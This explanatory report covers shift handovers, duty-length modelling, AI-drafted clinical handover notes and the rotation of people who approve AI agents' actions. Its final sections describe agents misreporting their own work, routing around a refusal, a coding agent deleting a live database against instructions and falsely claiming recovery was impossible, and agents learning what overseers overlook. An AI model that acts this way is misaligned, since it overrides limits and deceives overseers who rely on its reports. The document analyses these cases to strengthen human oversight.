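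One controller in the tower was handling both helicopters and airliners. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had five helicopters and five aeroplanes. Staff were available, and the supervisor could have assigned a second controller, but the supervisor told investigators that one had not been needed because there was only one helicopter at a time.

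Under the union's agreement with the FAA, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but this limit did not cover supervisors. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, says some supervise for a whole shift without the relief periods controllers get. The NTSB recommended time limits for supervisors too. She cites a simulation in which people who had been on task for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex problems, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path.

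The NTSB also found that the supervisor was unlikely to have been fatigued, judging by his sleep and how long he had been awake. The two findings are compatible because someone can be well rested and still lose concentration after watching the same scene for two hours. A short break may restore it. Among en route controllers, errors showed no clear rise over the first hour and a half on position, but few controllers stayed on position much longer.

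Nobody measured his alertness, so the NTSB inferred it from his long time on position and what he failed to notice. The helicopter and airliner positions were already combined when he came on duty, so at least one newcomer had looked at that arrangement and left it alone. A relief supervisor who took over at half past eight would have had 18 minutes to understand the traffic before the collision, while one who took over an hour earlier would have had a better chance.

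### How long should a duty last?

A simple model shows how an organisation could weigh tiredness against handovers. Suppose that a fresh person makes errors at a rate of a per hour, and that the rate rises by b with each hour on duty. Over a duty of T hours, that person makes aT + bT²/2 errors. The handover causes h more. Dividing the sum by T gives the errors per hour:

errors per hour = h/T + a + bT/2

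As duties get longer, the rate of handover errors, h/T, falls because there are fewer handovers, while the rate of fatigue errors, bT/2, rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −h/T² + b/2, is zero, which gives a best duty length of T = √(2h/b). At that length, handovers and fatigue cause equal numbers of errors.

The duty-hour trials do not provide values for h and b, because shortening a shift changes tiredness and the number of handovers at the same time. The values used here are purely illustrative. Let h be 0.5 extra errors per 1,000 handovers, and let b be 0.02 errors per 1,000 hours for each further hour on duty. The best length is then √(2 × 0.5 / 0.02) = √50, or about 7 hours. If a fresh person makes one error per 1,000 hours, the totals are as follows:

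| Length of duty | Errors from handovers, per 1,000 hours | Errors from fatigue | Total, including a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.500 | 0.010 | 1.510 |
| 2 hours | 0.250 | 0.020 | 1.270 |
| 4 hours | 0.125 | 0.040 | 1.165 |
| 7 hours | 0.071 | 0.070 | 1.141 |
| 8 hours | 0.063 | 0.080 | 1.143 |
| 12 hours | 0.042 | 0.120 | 1.162 |
| 24 hours | 0.021 | 0.240 | 1.261 |

For duties of 4 to 12 hours, the total number of errors varies by only about 2%. A post staffed all year would have 10.2 errors with four-hour duties and 10.0 with seven-hour duties. Very short and very long duties are much worse. If fresh people made almost no errors, the length of duty would matter more in relative terms, but four-hour duties would still be only about 17% worse than the best length.

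In this example, improving the handover reduces errors more than adjusting the length of duty. If a better protocol halved h, errors from handovers and fatigue together would fall from 0.141 to 0.106 per 1,000 hours with no change to the rota. The best length of duty would then fall to 5 hours, but switching to it would reduce errors only slightly more, to 0.100.

The best length also depends heavily on the job. If HandiCAP is right that daytime handovers between anaesthetists do little or no harm, h is close to zero in those operations and there is little reason to keep a tired anaesthetist on. In a job where the newcomer needs an hour to understand the situation, h may be large enough to justify a long duty. The best length grows with the square root of h, so h has to be four times as large to double it.

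### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the errors that a newcomer catches. Suppose people sometimes misunderstand a situation and cannot see their own mistake, so it does harm until somebody new arrives. A mistake made at a random moment lasts half a duty on average, so the harm per hour is proportional to T/2, like the harm from fatigue, and has the same effect as a larger b. If this harm were as large as the harm from fatigue in the example, b would double to 0.04 and the best duty length would fall from 7 hours to 5. This assumes that the newcomer always notices the mistake, but several people at Three Mile Island did not.

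Fatigue probably does not rise steadily over a shift. The systematic review describes a study in which emergency doctors' thinking was impaired after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. If errors stay level for many hours and then rise steeply, the best time to change people is just before the rise. The time of day matters too, since someone who starts at three in the morning may already be tired.

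The risk of a handover also depends on when it happens. After twelve hours, the person handing over has more to pass on than after four, and is more tired. A handover in the middle of a task, like the one at Ottawa airport, is riskier than one at the end. A rota that lets people stay another twenty minutes to finish a task may prevent more errors than one with the ideal shift length.

The model also assumes that the organisation can find enough people. A half-hour overlap at each handover adds 12.5% to the staff time needed for four-hour duties, but only about 4% for twelve-hour duties. An organisation that shortens duties without paying for the extra time will have to cut the overlap or give each person more work, as happened in the ROSTERS units.

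Finally, the model treats every change as a replacement. A fifteen-minute break restores some alertness, and the person who returns still knows the history of the job. A second person who joins for half an hour can question the current explanation while the first stays in charge. Both options take staff time, but when someone has been stuck on the same problem for two hours, calling in a colleague to help is likely to be safer than sending the first person home.

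## Can AI-written summaries carry the information across?

Anyone who joins or takes over a job needs an account of what has happened so far. Some hospitals now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft that account from the patient's record.

### How a model writes a handover note

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at three hospitals in Taiwan. When a nurse selects a patient, the software collects data from the hospital's records, such as vital signs from the past eight hours, laboratory results from the past 48 and radiology reports from the past 24. It sends each batch to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its own instructions. The model extracts the laboratory values and marks the abnormal ones, condenses notes into a paragraph on the reason for admission, and drafts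 recommendations for the next shift. The nurse then checks, edits and confirms the note.

Information can be lost at every step. In the case of Mr Hall, the patient with pneumonia and heart failure, the doctor decided against giving more fluid. If the doctor never wrote that down, no software can find it. If an X-ray taken when he arrived, more than 24 hours ago, showed fluid on his lungs, the time limit would exclude it. The summary might also be accurate but dangerous, if the model wrote that fluid raised his blood pressure and left out that it made him breathless.

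When the model summarises, it may fill a gap with something plausible but invented. The Taiwanese instructions were not to infer anything, but the model could hardly recommend "priority interventions" without inferring. A nurse who knows the patient may spot an invented temperature, but she is less likely to notice a missing item.

### An early test in an emergency department

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used the records of 1,600 patients admitted from a New York hospital's emergency department. The handovers were between teams, not shifts. The researchers used simple rules to copy test results, vital signs and medicines into each note. One language model then selected the sentences most likely to matter, and a second, Llama 2, summarised them. Selection was necessary because Llama 2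 could process only about 3,000 words at a time.

The AI notes scored much higher than the doctors' notes on automatic measures. They scored 0.322 against 0.088 for word pairs shared with a reference version, and 0.691 against 0.456 for how well the source notes supported the text. But the researchers had edited the reference versions and had trained the model on notes edited in the same way, so a close match was to be expected. Doctors also lost points for using shorthand and for adding things they knew that were not in the record, although that extra knowledge is one of the best reasons to have a doctor write the note.

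Three emergency physicians then read both notes for 50 patients and preferred the doctors' on every measure:

| Average rating out of 5 | AI note | Doctor's note |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

To rate safety, the physicians assumed that nobody had corrected the AI note before use. They found no life-threatening problems and judged that the few invented statements posed little or no risk. Omissions were more worrying. In 13 of 150 ratings (8.7%), a physician gave the AI note's omissions the second-worst safety score, which none of the doctors' notes received for omissions. Faulty logic received the same score in 11 ratings.

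All three physicians were co-authors who had helped prepare the training data, and the first author works for the company Abstractive Health. These interests would tend to bias the results towards the AI notes, so the finding that the AI notes were worse is fairly convincing.

### What later studies found

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a larger test, in which 22 senior doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, compared AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They rated the two kinds about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. But the AI summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 for the doctors' summaries. The AI summaries also had a higher average score for potential harm, 0.84 against 0.36, although both scores are low on a scale that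 runs to 7.

Some mistakes in AI-written summaries affect the most important information in a handover. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), GPT-4 drafted summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 patients. The emergency clinicians who were handing over had safety concerns about 6% of the summaries. Some disagreed with how the model had described a patient's stability, the first item in I-PASS. A doctor receiving the summary, who didn't know the patient as these clinicians did, would have had less reason to doubt it.

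*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written summaries of 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. The average rating was 4.6 out of 5, but several times a summary listed a drug as given when a doctor on the call had said it was ready or under consideration. A doctor who believes a patient has already had a blood thinner may not give one. Two summaries put events in the wrong order. The raters often disagreed, so the average is not very reliable, but the specific mistakes are easy to check against the recordings.

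A small error rate per sentence can still leave errors in many handover notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, of which 1.47% contained an invented statement. At that rate, about one in four 20-sentence handover notes would contain at least one, if the errors are independent. A nurse taking over 12 patients would read three or four invented statements on average if nobody had corrected the notes. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the inventions as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

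Omissions are even more common. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and they agreed on at least one important omission in 24 of them. Doctors also leave out a great deal, as the Geneva simulations showed, so this does not prove that AI summaries are less complete than human ones.

Models also have difficulty detecting doubt. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested a different use of AI, finding what nurses have covered in a spoken handover. On invented conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 out of 1 at detecting items such as allergies and pending tests, but 0.41 at detecting vague or uncertain statements such as "I think ENT reviewed him". The two nurses who labelled the conversations barely agreed on what counted as uncertain,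 so the low score may partly reflect an unclear task. The model scored much higher (0.84) when a nurse openly said that she did not know something.

The Taiwanese study covered far more handovers than any of these, but it measured time rather than errors. After the hospitals introduced the system, nurses finished each note about a minute faster. They edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues did not separate edits that corrected a mistake from those that just added a detail.

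Some of the study's figures also look wrong. In all 27 combinations of hospital, shift and month, the time the model took to write a draft is 15% of the time the nurse took to check it. That would be extremely unlikely if the software had timed the two steps separately. At one hospital, the number of edited drafts was the same in October and November for each of the three shifts, although the total number of notes changed. The overall time saving may still be real, but the study is poor evidence of how carefully nurses checked the drafts.

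Most of these hospital studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. Whether patients do better is still unclear. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, finds less evidence about outcomes for AI summaries than for AI that takes notes during a consultation. The University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial (SHIFT)* is enrolling hospital doctors and will randomly assign some of them to receive AI drafts.

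### Plant logs and air traffic control

Factories and process plants already use AI for shift logs. Some products fill in the log from control system data, and others turn an operator's speech into text. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) note that most of the evidence on these products comes from industry materials rather than peer-reviewed studies. The reported benefits are speed and fuller logs. Neither shows how much the next shift still has to find out.

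The hospital results suggest what could go wrong elsewhere. At Texas City, a model working only from the operators' log could have tidied up "Brought in some raff to unit", but it could not have added which pipes were full. In a control tower, the mistake that Wrenn and colleagues found would be especially dangerous, because an aircraft that a controller is about to clear for takeoff is very different from one already cleared. A tower summary would also go out of date within seconds.

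### Receiving a summary is not the same as understanding it

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) examines three commercial products in which an AI agent passes a customer to a human colleague. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant data. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of what it has already tried. None of the three tests whether the colleague has understood the information.

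In most of the hospital studies, reviewers or outgoing staff rated the notes, but nobody tested the doctors who would have to act on them. Readers can fail to take in even a good note. In the refinery experiment, incoming operators recalled only about half of the expected items even after a handover with the better log.

Zhu and colleagues suggest testing the receiving team before relying on the handover. The team would have to explain what it is taking over, apply the information to a problem, find the right expert and say which questions remain open. On a ward, the day doctor could ask the night doctor what she would do if Mr Hall's blood pressure fell to 86. Her answer would show more about her understanding than a read-back, since she could repeat "no more fluid" without knowing why. So far, Zhu and colleagues have only applied their proposals to hypothetical cases.

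### When an AI system summarises its own work

In most of these hospital studies, the AI summarised what people had done. An approver may instead have to rely on an AI system's account of its own actions. Suppose an AI agent has spent the night moving a company's customer records to a new database. It asks an approver who came on duty ten minutes ago for permission to delete the old database, and writes in its summary that a full backup exists.

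If the backup failed and the agent misread the result, the same mistake produced both the request and the summary supporting it. The summary could also be accurate but leave out that the agent skipped a check that kept failing. If training rewarded the agent for getting its work approved, it may have learned to describe that work favourably. Human workers can misreport their work for similar reasons. Asking the agent more questions may not help much, because the answers come from the same source.

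One remedy is a record that the agent does not write and cannot change. Here, the storage system's own log would show whether the backup finished. Bishop and colleagues tested something similar with people. Thirteen students played a computer game for ten minutes, fetching medicines and carrying messages for five patients, then wrote a report for whoever might take over. The game automatically logged their movements and deliveries, but not what the patients had said.

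The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine each student's report with the log. In one version, the model received both and wrote a summary. In the other, software first turned both into lists of facts, noted where each fact came from, flagged contradictions and removed outdated items. The researchers then estimated how much searching each report would save the next player and how much effort its false statements would waste. The step-by-step version saved more than three times as much searching as the students' reports (549 units against 159). Its false statements wasted 46 units of effort, compared with 136 for the students' reports and 180 for the simple summary. The simple summary repeated the students' mistakes and added new ones.

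With a newer model, GPT-5.6, the simple summary did about as well as the step-by-step one, so the extra procedure may matter less as models improve. The independent log was still useful because it could contradict what a student had misremembered. However, nobody continued the game from any of the reports, so the savings are only estimates. The game's log was also accurate by design, whereas a summary based on readings from the faulty gauge at Texas City would have been wrong. About a third of what the students wrote was advice that no log contained, such as which tasks to do first.

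Another remedy is to link each statement to its source. Wrenn and colleagues suggest quoting the transcript so that doctors can check critical points, though they did not try it. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes a handover tool that shows nurses the patient's record beside the AI text. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a method that flags weakly supported passages, rewrites them and records the changes. Bishop and colleagues tracked the source of every fact but left the labels out of the finished reports, so their study did not test whether readers would use them. Someone worn down by constant approval requests might not open the links. Links also cannot reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link.

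The third remedy is to have a different system write or check the summary. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a panel of language models can reliably stand in for experts when checking the facts in clinical summaries. Finding what is missing is harder for language models, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In the test of 25 hospital summaries, a general-purpose model found an omission that both clinicians confirmed in only 12 summaries, half as many as *OmitEHR*, a tool built to find omissions. But both clinicians confirmed only 28% of the omissions that *OmitEHR* suggested, so a reader would have to sort through many doubtful warnings.

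These checkers worked on summaries of medical care, not on an agent's account of its own actions. For the database, the second system would need to read the storage log itself, because it could not detect a skipped check from the agent's summary alone.

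## What would rotation cost when people approve the actions of AI systems?

AI agents need an approver's consent for actions that could do serious harm or be hard to undo. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives examples such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and releasing sensitive information outside an organisation. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, at the companies that build the most advanced AI.

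### The approver's task

When an agent reaches such an action, the software pauses it and asks for approval. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the request with its exact parameters and a risk assessment, sends it to the approver and suspends that part of the work while the agent is free to do other tasks. If the approver agrees, the software resumes from the saved request, and if the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons. If nobody answers in time, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* either ends the task or keeps it on hold, depending on the organisation's settings.

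A request can go out of date while it waits for approval. Suppose an agent asks to delete an old customer database, and another program overwrites the only backup before the approver answers. Running the saved request unchanged would destroy the last copy. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a safer arrangement in which the software checks the action again after a person approves it. This second check would catch the problem if it covers the backup.

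The approver also needs to know what the agent has already done. An agent might be allowed to export a customer list and to email files to a supplier, but doing both would leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with such sequences and compares approval screens. The conventional screen doesn't show the action's exact parameters, the policy that applies, or the earlier steps. If the export happened before a shift change, the new approver would see only a routine email on that screen.

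### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Most of the evidence on how well people approve AI actions comes from programmers and other users supervising their own agents, not from staff employed as approvers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. We can't tell from these reports how often approval works, because they all concern damage.

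In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 that went too far, or 40%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, and not necessarily greater trust in the agent.

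People can also miss defects when they make an effort to check. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what the agent had produced, but they never ran the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although they caught far more defects in some than in others. An approver may therefore feel sure of a decision without good reason.

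Longer experience may help approvers less than it helps people in other jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to judge the agent's work. The paper mostly cites studies of people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, so the effect on full-time approvers could be larger or smaller.

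Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, including periods of working without AI. Shifts should help with tiredness, but a rested newcomer who faces just as many prompts may soon approve them as quickly as the last person did. Sending approvers fewer requests seems a better remedy, though it may not be enough. In the overreach experiment, some participants wrote permission rules in advance so that they had to decide on only certain actions. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. The comparison with 40% is unreliable because their own rules had selected those actions.

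### The missing measurement

No known study measures what happens when one approver of AI actions takes over from another. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks among several people, but do not estimate the downsides of the resulting handovers.

Several papers on AI use "handoff" to mean something other than a shift handover. Pistillo and colleagues use it for companies turning over AI research, and eventually the decisions about it, to AI agents. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use it for switching control of a project between a person and an AI agent. Their model applies a penalty for each switch, but they assumed that penalty rather than measuring it.

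The closest measured case may be bank lending, where loan officers also approve or refuse requests based on a history that the files only partly record. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied what happened at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, when loan officers were absent or left. A client's chance of getting a new loan fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the 6.0% average. Clients applied less often, and the bank approved a smaller share of their applications. Clients in good standing also became about a fifth more likely to fall behind on their payments.

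The effect on clients depended on the reason for the change. When an officer fell seriously ill and could not brief anyone, lending to that officer's clients fell by a fifth. An officer who resigned usually had a few weeks to brief the successor, and had a reputation to protect in a small industry. After resignations, lending did not fall and defaults did not rise, although more clients missed a month's payment.

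Part of the loss at the bank came from clients' loyalty to a particular person, which has no obvious equivalent when an AI agent makes the request. The drop in approvals is more relevant, and resembles the slower discharges that Manzoor and colleagues found when new doctors took over wards in Toronto. A new approver may likewise refuse or delay sound requests because the case is unfamiliar. This slows the work but is safer than approving requests without understanding them.

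An organisation could measure the effect of its own handovers by planting requests that an approver ought to refuse, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a way to detect tired reviewers. Some would arrive soon after a handover and others in the middle of a shift. If approvers wrongly accepted 40% in the middle of a shift and 50% just after a handover, the organisation would need about 390 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three handovers a day and one planted request after every second handover, that would take about nine months. The requests should be ones that only somebody who knows the case would refuse, and the software must never carry them out. The result would probably understate how much handovers increase wrong approvals, because the incoming approver is also better rested.

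### Why organisations rotate officials

Organisations rotate staff to limit the risks of keeping someone in one post too long, as well as to manage tiredness. An official who deals with the same applicants for years may come to see things their way, which political scientists call capture. The official may also take bribes or become so entrenched that nobody can overrule them. Someone who approves AI actions could face similar pressure from a colleague who wants a model released or an outsider who wants data.

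Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004) and in more detail in the working paper *Staff Rotation* (1999). Students in Bonn played 30 rounds as firms or public officials. In each round a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest option and a harmful one, which earned the firm 20 talers more, cost the official six and took three from each of the 16 other players. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all they had earned in the game. The computer formed new pairs each round for 54 students, while another 36, from an earlier experiment, had kept the same partner throughout. The average offer was 44% lower with rotation, at 1.65 talers compared with 2.93. Officials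 chose the harmful option two thirds less often, in 14.3% of rounds compared with 43.3%.

This is a large effect, but Abbink points out that the game left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as training and lost familiarity with the work. A later experiment, *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, also found that rotation reduced accepted bribes and harmful decisions, but not the share of firms that offered bribes.

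Bergin (2023), in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, reviewed the research on customs services and found that support for rotation came almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments, with little evidence from real offices. Corrupt networks in Serbia quickly adapted when officials moved to new border crossings. In Mexico, a customs official sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups. One economic model suggests that rotation can increase corruption if go-betweens who stay in place build a connection with each new official and sell it to many clients. An approval post could have the same weakness if its permanent support staff decide which requests the approver sees and how those requests are presented.

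The Chilean bank provides some supporting evidence from outside the laboratory. Drexler and Schoar think that some officers whom the bank later dismissed had hidden bad loans by renewing them. Their successors wanted to start with a clean record, so they had a reason to report those loans. A new approver may be similarly willing to question permissions that a predecessor granted.

### Three kinds of change

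The effect of rotation depends on when the change happens:

| When the approver changes | Does it interrupt a decision? | What the newcomer may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Between shifts, while a case is open | Always | The history of the case and the reasoning so far |
| Between cases | No | What happened in earlier cases |
| At the end of a term | Only if the person leaves cases unfinished | What the predecessor learned over months or years |

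Abbink's officials changed partners between rounds, after each decision was complete. The experiment therefore supports giving the next case to somebody else, but not replacing an approver halfway through a case, which happens at shift changes because people need sleep. Anti-corruption policies don't usually require such frequent changes either. According to Bergin, the most common posting before rotation at European Union border agencies was five years.

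Changing approvers between cases still makes it harder to notice a pattern across several cases, as with the sticking gauge at Buncefield. If an agent wrongly reports a successful backup once a week and five approvers each see one of those reports, each could think the mistake was isolated.

Yan and colleagues analysed records of coding agents and of agents working on multi-step tasks. Models that included an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. The analysis was exploratory, and one of its two test sets contained only 52 errors, but it is still a good reason to give every new approver a list of the agent's recent mistakes along with the current request.

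The effect of replacing someone at the end of a term is harder to assess because the replacement is often a beginner. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* cites a study in which the odds of death after complex heart operations were 30% higher when trainee surgeons had changed over. Inexperience could account for that, so an organisation that replaces one experienced approver with another might see less harm.

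### A case that stays open for 72 hours

A post staffed day and night has 1,095 handovers a year with eight-hour shifts and 730 with twelve-hour shifts. Few short decisions would span a handover. If a request takes 20 minutes to decide and can arrive at any time, the chance that an eight-hour shift ends during those 20 minutes is one in 24.

A case that opens partway through a shift and stays open for 72 hours goes through nine handovers if shifts last eight hours, or six if they last twelve. The table shows how much of the original information the last approver would have if each handover preserved the same share and nobody recovered what was lost.

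| Kept at each handover | After 6 handovers | After 9 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 95% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 53% | 39% |

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the retention rate for approvers. If each of nine handovers kept 90% of the information, the last approver would have 39% of it. A log that let each newcomer recover half of what was lost at their handover would raise that to 63%. The loss would also be smaller if the same three people covered all three days.

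One approver could handle a case from start to finish to avoid handovers, but requests would then wait while she was off duty. If she worked eight hours a day and requests arrived at random times, two thirds would arrive while she was away and wait eight hours on average. The average wait across all requests would be five hours and 20 minutes. That delay is acceptable for deleting an old database, but not for blocking a bank account that a thief is emptying.

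A compromise is to give each long case an owner who makes every decision that can wait. The approver on duty would handle only urgent requests and would choose a reversible action where possible, such as freezing an account for a few hours instead of closing it. The duty approver would still need a short briefing, but decisions that are hard to undo would stay with the person who knows the case best.

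### Design choices and the evidence for them

Changing approvers between cases, rather than during them, is the easiest option to justify, because keeping a short case with one person has almost no downside, even if handovers during a case do little harm. If the organisation also assigns cases at random, nobody can time a request to reach a lenient approver. The stolen schedule in Mexico shows the risk of a predictable rota.

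Staggering approvers' terms is sensible because someone who remembers the earlier work is always there. But in Toronto, separating the senior doctors' changeover from the residents' made no clear difference. Manzoor and colleagues note that all the entry-level residents still changed on the same day, which may have delayed scans and specialist advice. Staggering the approvers might similarly achieve little if the engineers who answer their questions all change at once.

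The Chilean results suggest that advance notice matters more. An approver who knows their leaving date can finish cases and brief a successor, but anyone hoping to influence the approver could also exploit it. The organisation can reduce that risk by announcing when people will leave but not who will get which case.

Overlapping shifts give the incoming approver time to ask questions. With eight-hour shifts, a fifteen-minute overlap at each handover would add 274 staff hours a year, about 3% of the 8,760 hours that the post is open. No trial has isolated the effect of overlap, and in Boston the supervised overlap was only one of several changes. The length of the overlap could depend on the work, as at Dorval airport. The outgoing approver would then stay until someone has decided or postponed each request close to a decision.

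Recording reasons and rejected options is especially important with AI agents, because an agent may not stop when refused. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. For example, the day approver might forbid an agent to delete the old database because nobody has tested the backup. After the shift change, the agent might ask to free disk space on the same server. Under the design in *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent would have received the reasons for the refusal, but the new approver would know them only if the organisation passed them on.

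A useful record of a refusal would state what the agent asked for, why the approver refused and what would change that decision. The evidence for this is indirect. In the hospital studies, covering doctors often misunderstood the day team's reasons, but no experiment tested whether writing down rejected options prevents errors.

Read-back takes little effort, but the evidence for it as a separate measure is weak, because its use spread in the Argentine trial and preventable harm did not fall. A question such as "What will you do if it asks for more disk space?" would better test whether the newcomer understood the reason for the refusal.

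Postponing non-urgent approvals during a handover means the outgoing approver doesn't have to brief a colleague and judge a request at the same time. Such divided attention probably contributed to the Melbourne incident. With three 15-minute handovers a day, only about 3% of requests would be delayed, by seven or eight minutes on average. The system should keep these requests on hold when the time limit expires. Cancelling them would stop some legitimate work at every shift change and give staff a reason to rush.

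### How far the comparison holds

AI agents can act much faster than most of the systems in the earlier studies. An agent could take hundreds of steps during a ten-minute briefing between approvers, so the briefing may be out of date before it ends. This makes a handover riskier and the approver's position more like an air traffic controller's than a ward nurse's. The organisation can avoid much of the added risk by pausing the agent, or at least limiting it to harmless tasks, until the incoming approver has taken over.

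Rotating approvers is less disruptive when requests can wait. An aircraft keeps moving while controllers change places, but a request to delete a database can stay on hold until morning. Waiting does delay the work, however. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that sessions of its AI model, Claude, spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that sees its approvers as the bottleneck may press them to answer sooner, or give the decision to another AI system. Some requests, such as one to block a payment before it leaves the bank, cannot wait.

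Complete logs should also make rotation less disruptive, because a newcomer can look up almost any action the agent has taken. This only works if the logs exist and the newcomer can find what matters in them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Records of the agents' actions were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear at which points a person or a rule could stop the agent. Systems may have controls that their public documents leave out. Even a perfect log of the agent's actions does not contain the last approver's doubts, so the newcomer may still miss some of the reasoning behind earlier approvals.

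The last difference is that the agent may influence what the newcomer sees, because it writes the request, the explanation and the summary of earlier work. An agent can present a refused request differently to the next approver, even without intending to deceive anyone, whereas a patient's potassium level does not change because a new doctor has arrived. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Somebody who had watched the agent all day might have doubted that report, especially since the agent had already invented data and test results, but a newcomer would have had less reason to doubt it.

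This makes it riskier to change approvers during a case, particularly if the newcomer mainly reads the agent's own account. Never changing them is also risky. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could hide problems. An agent that has dealt with the same approver for months would have more chances to learn what that person overlooks, so giving its next case to somebody else could make those oversights harder to exploit.
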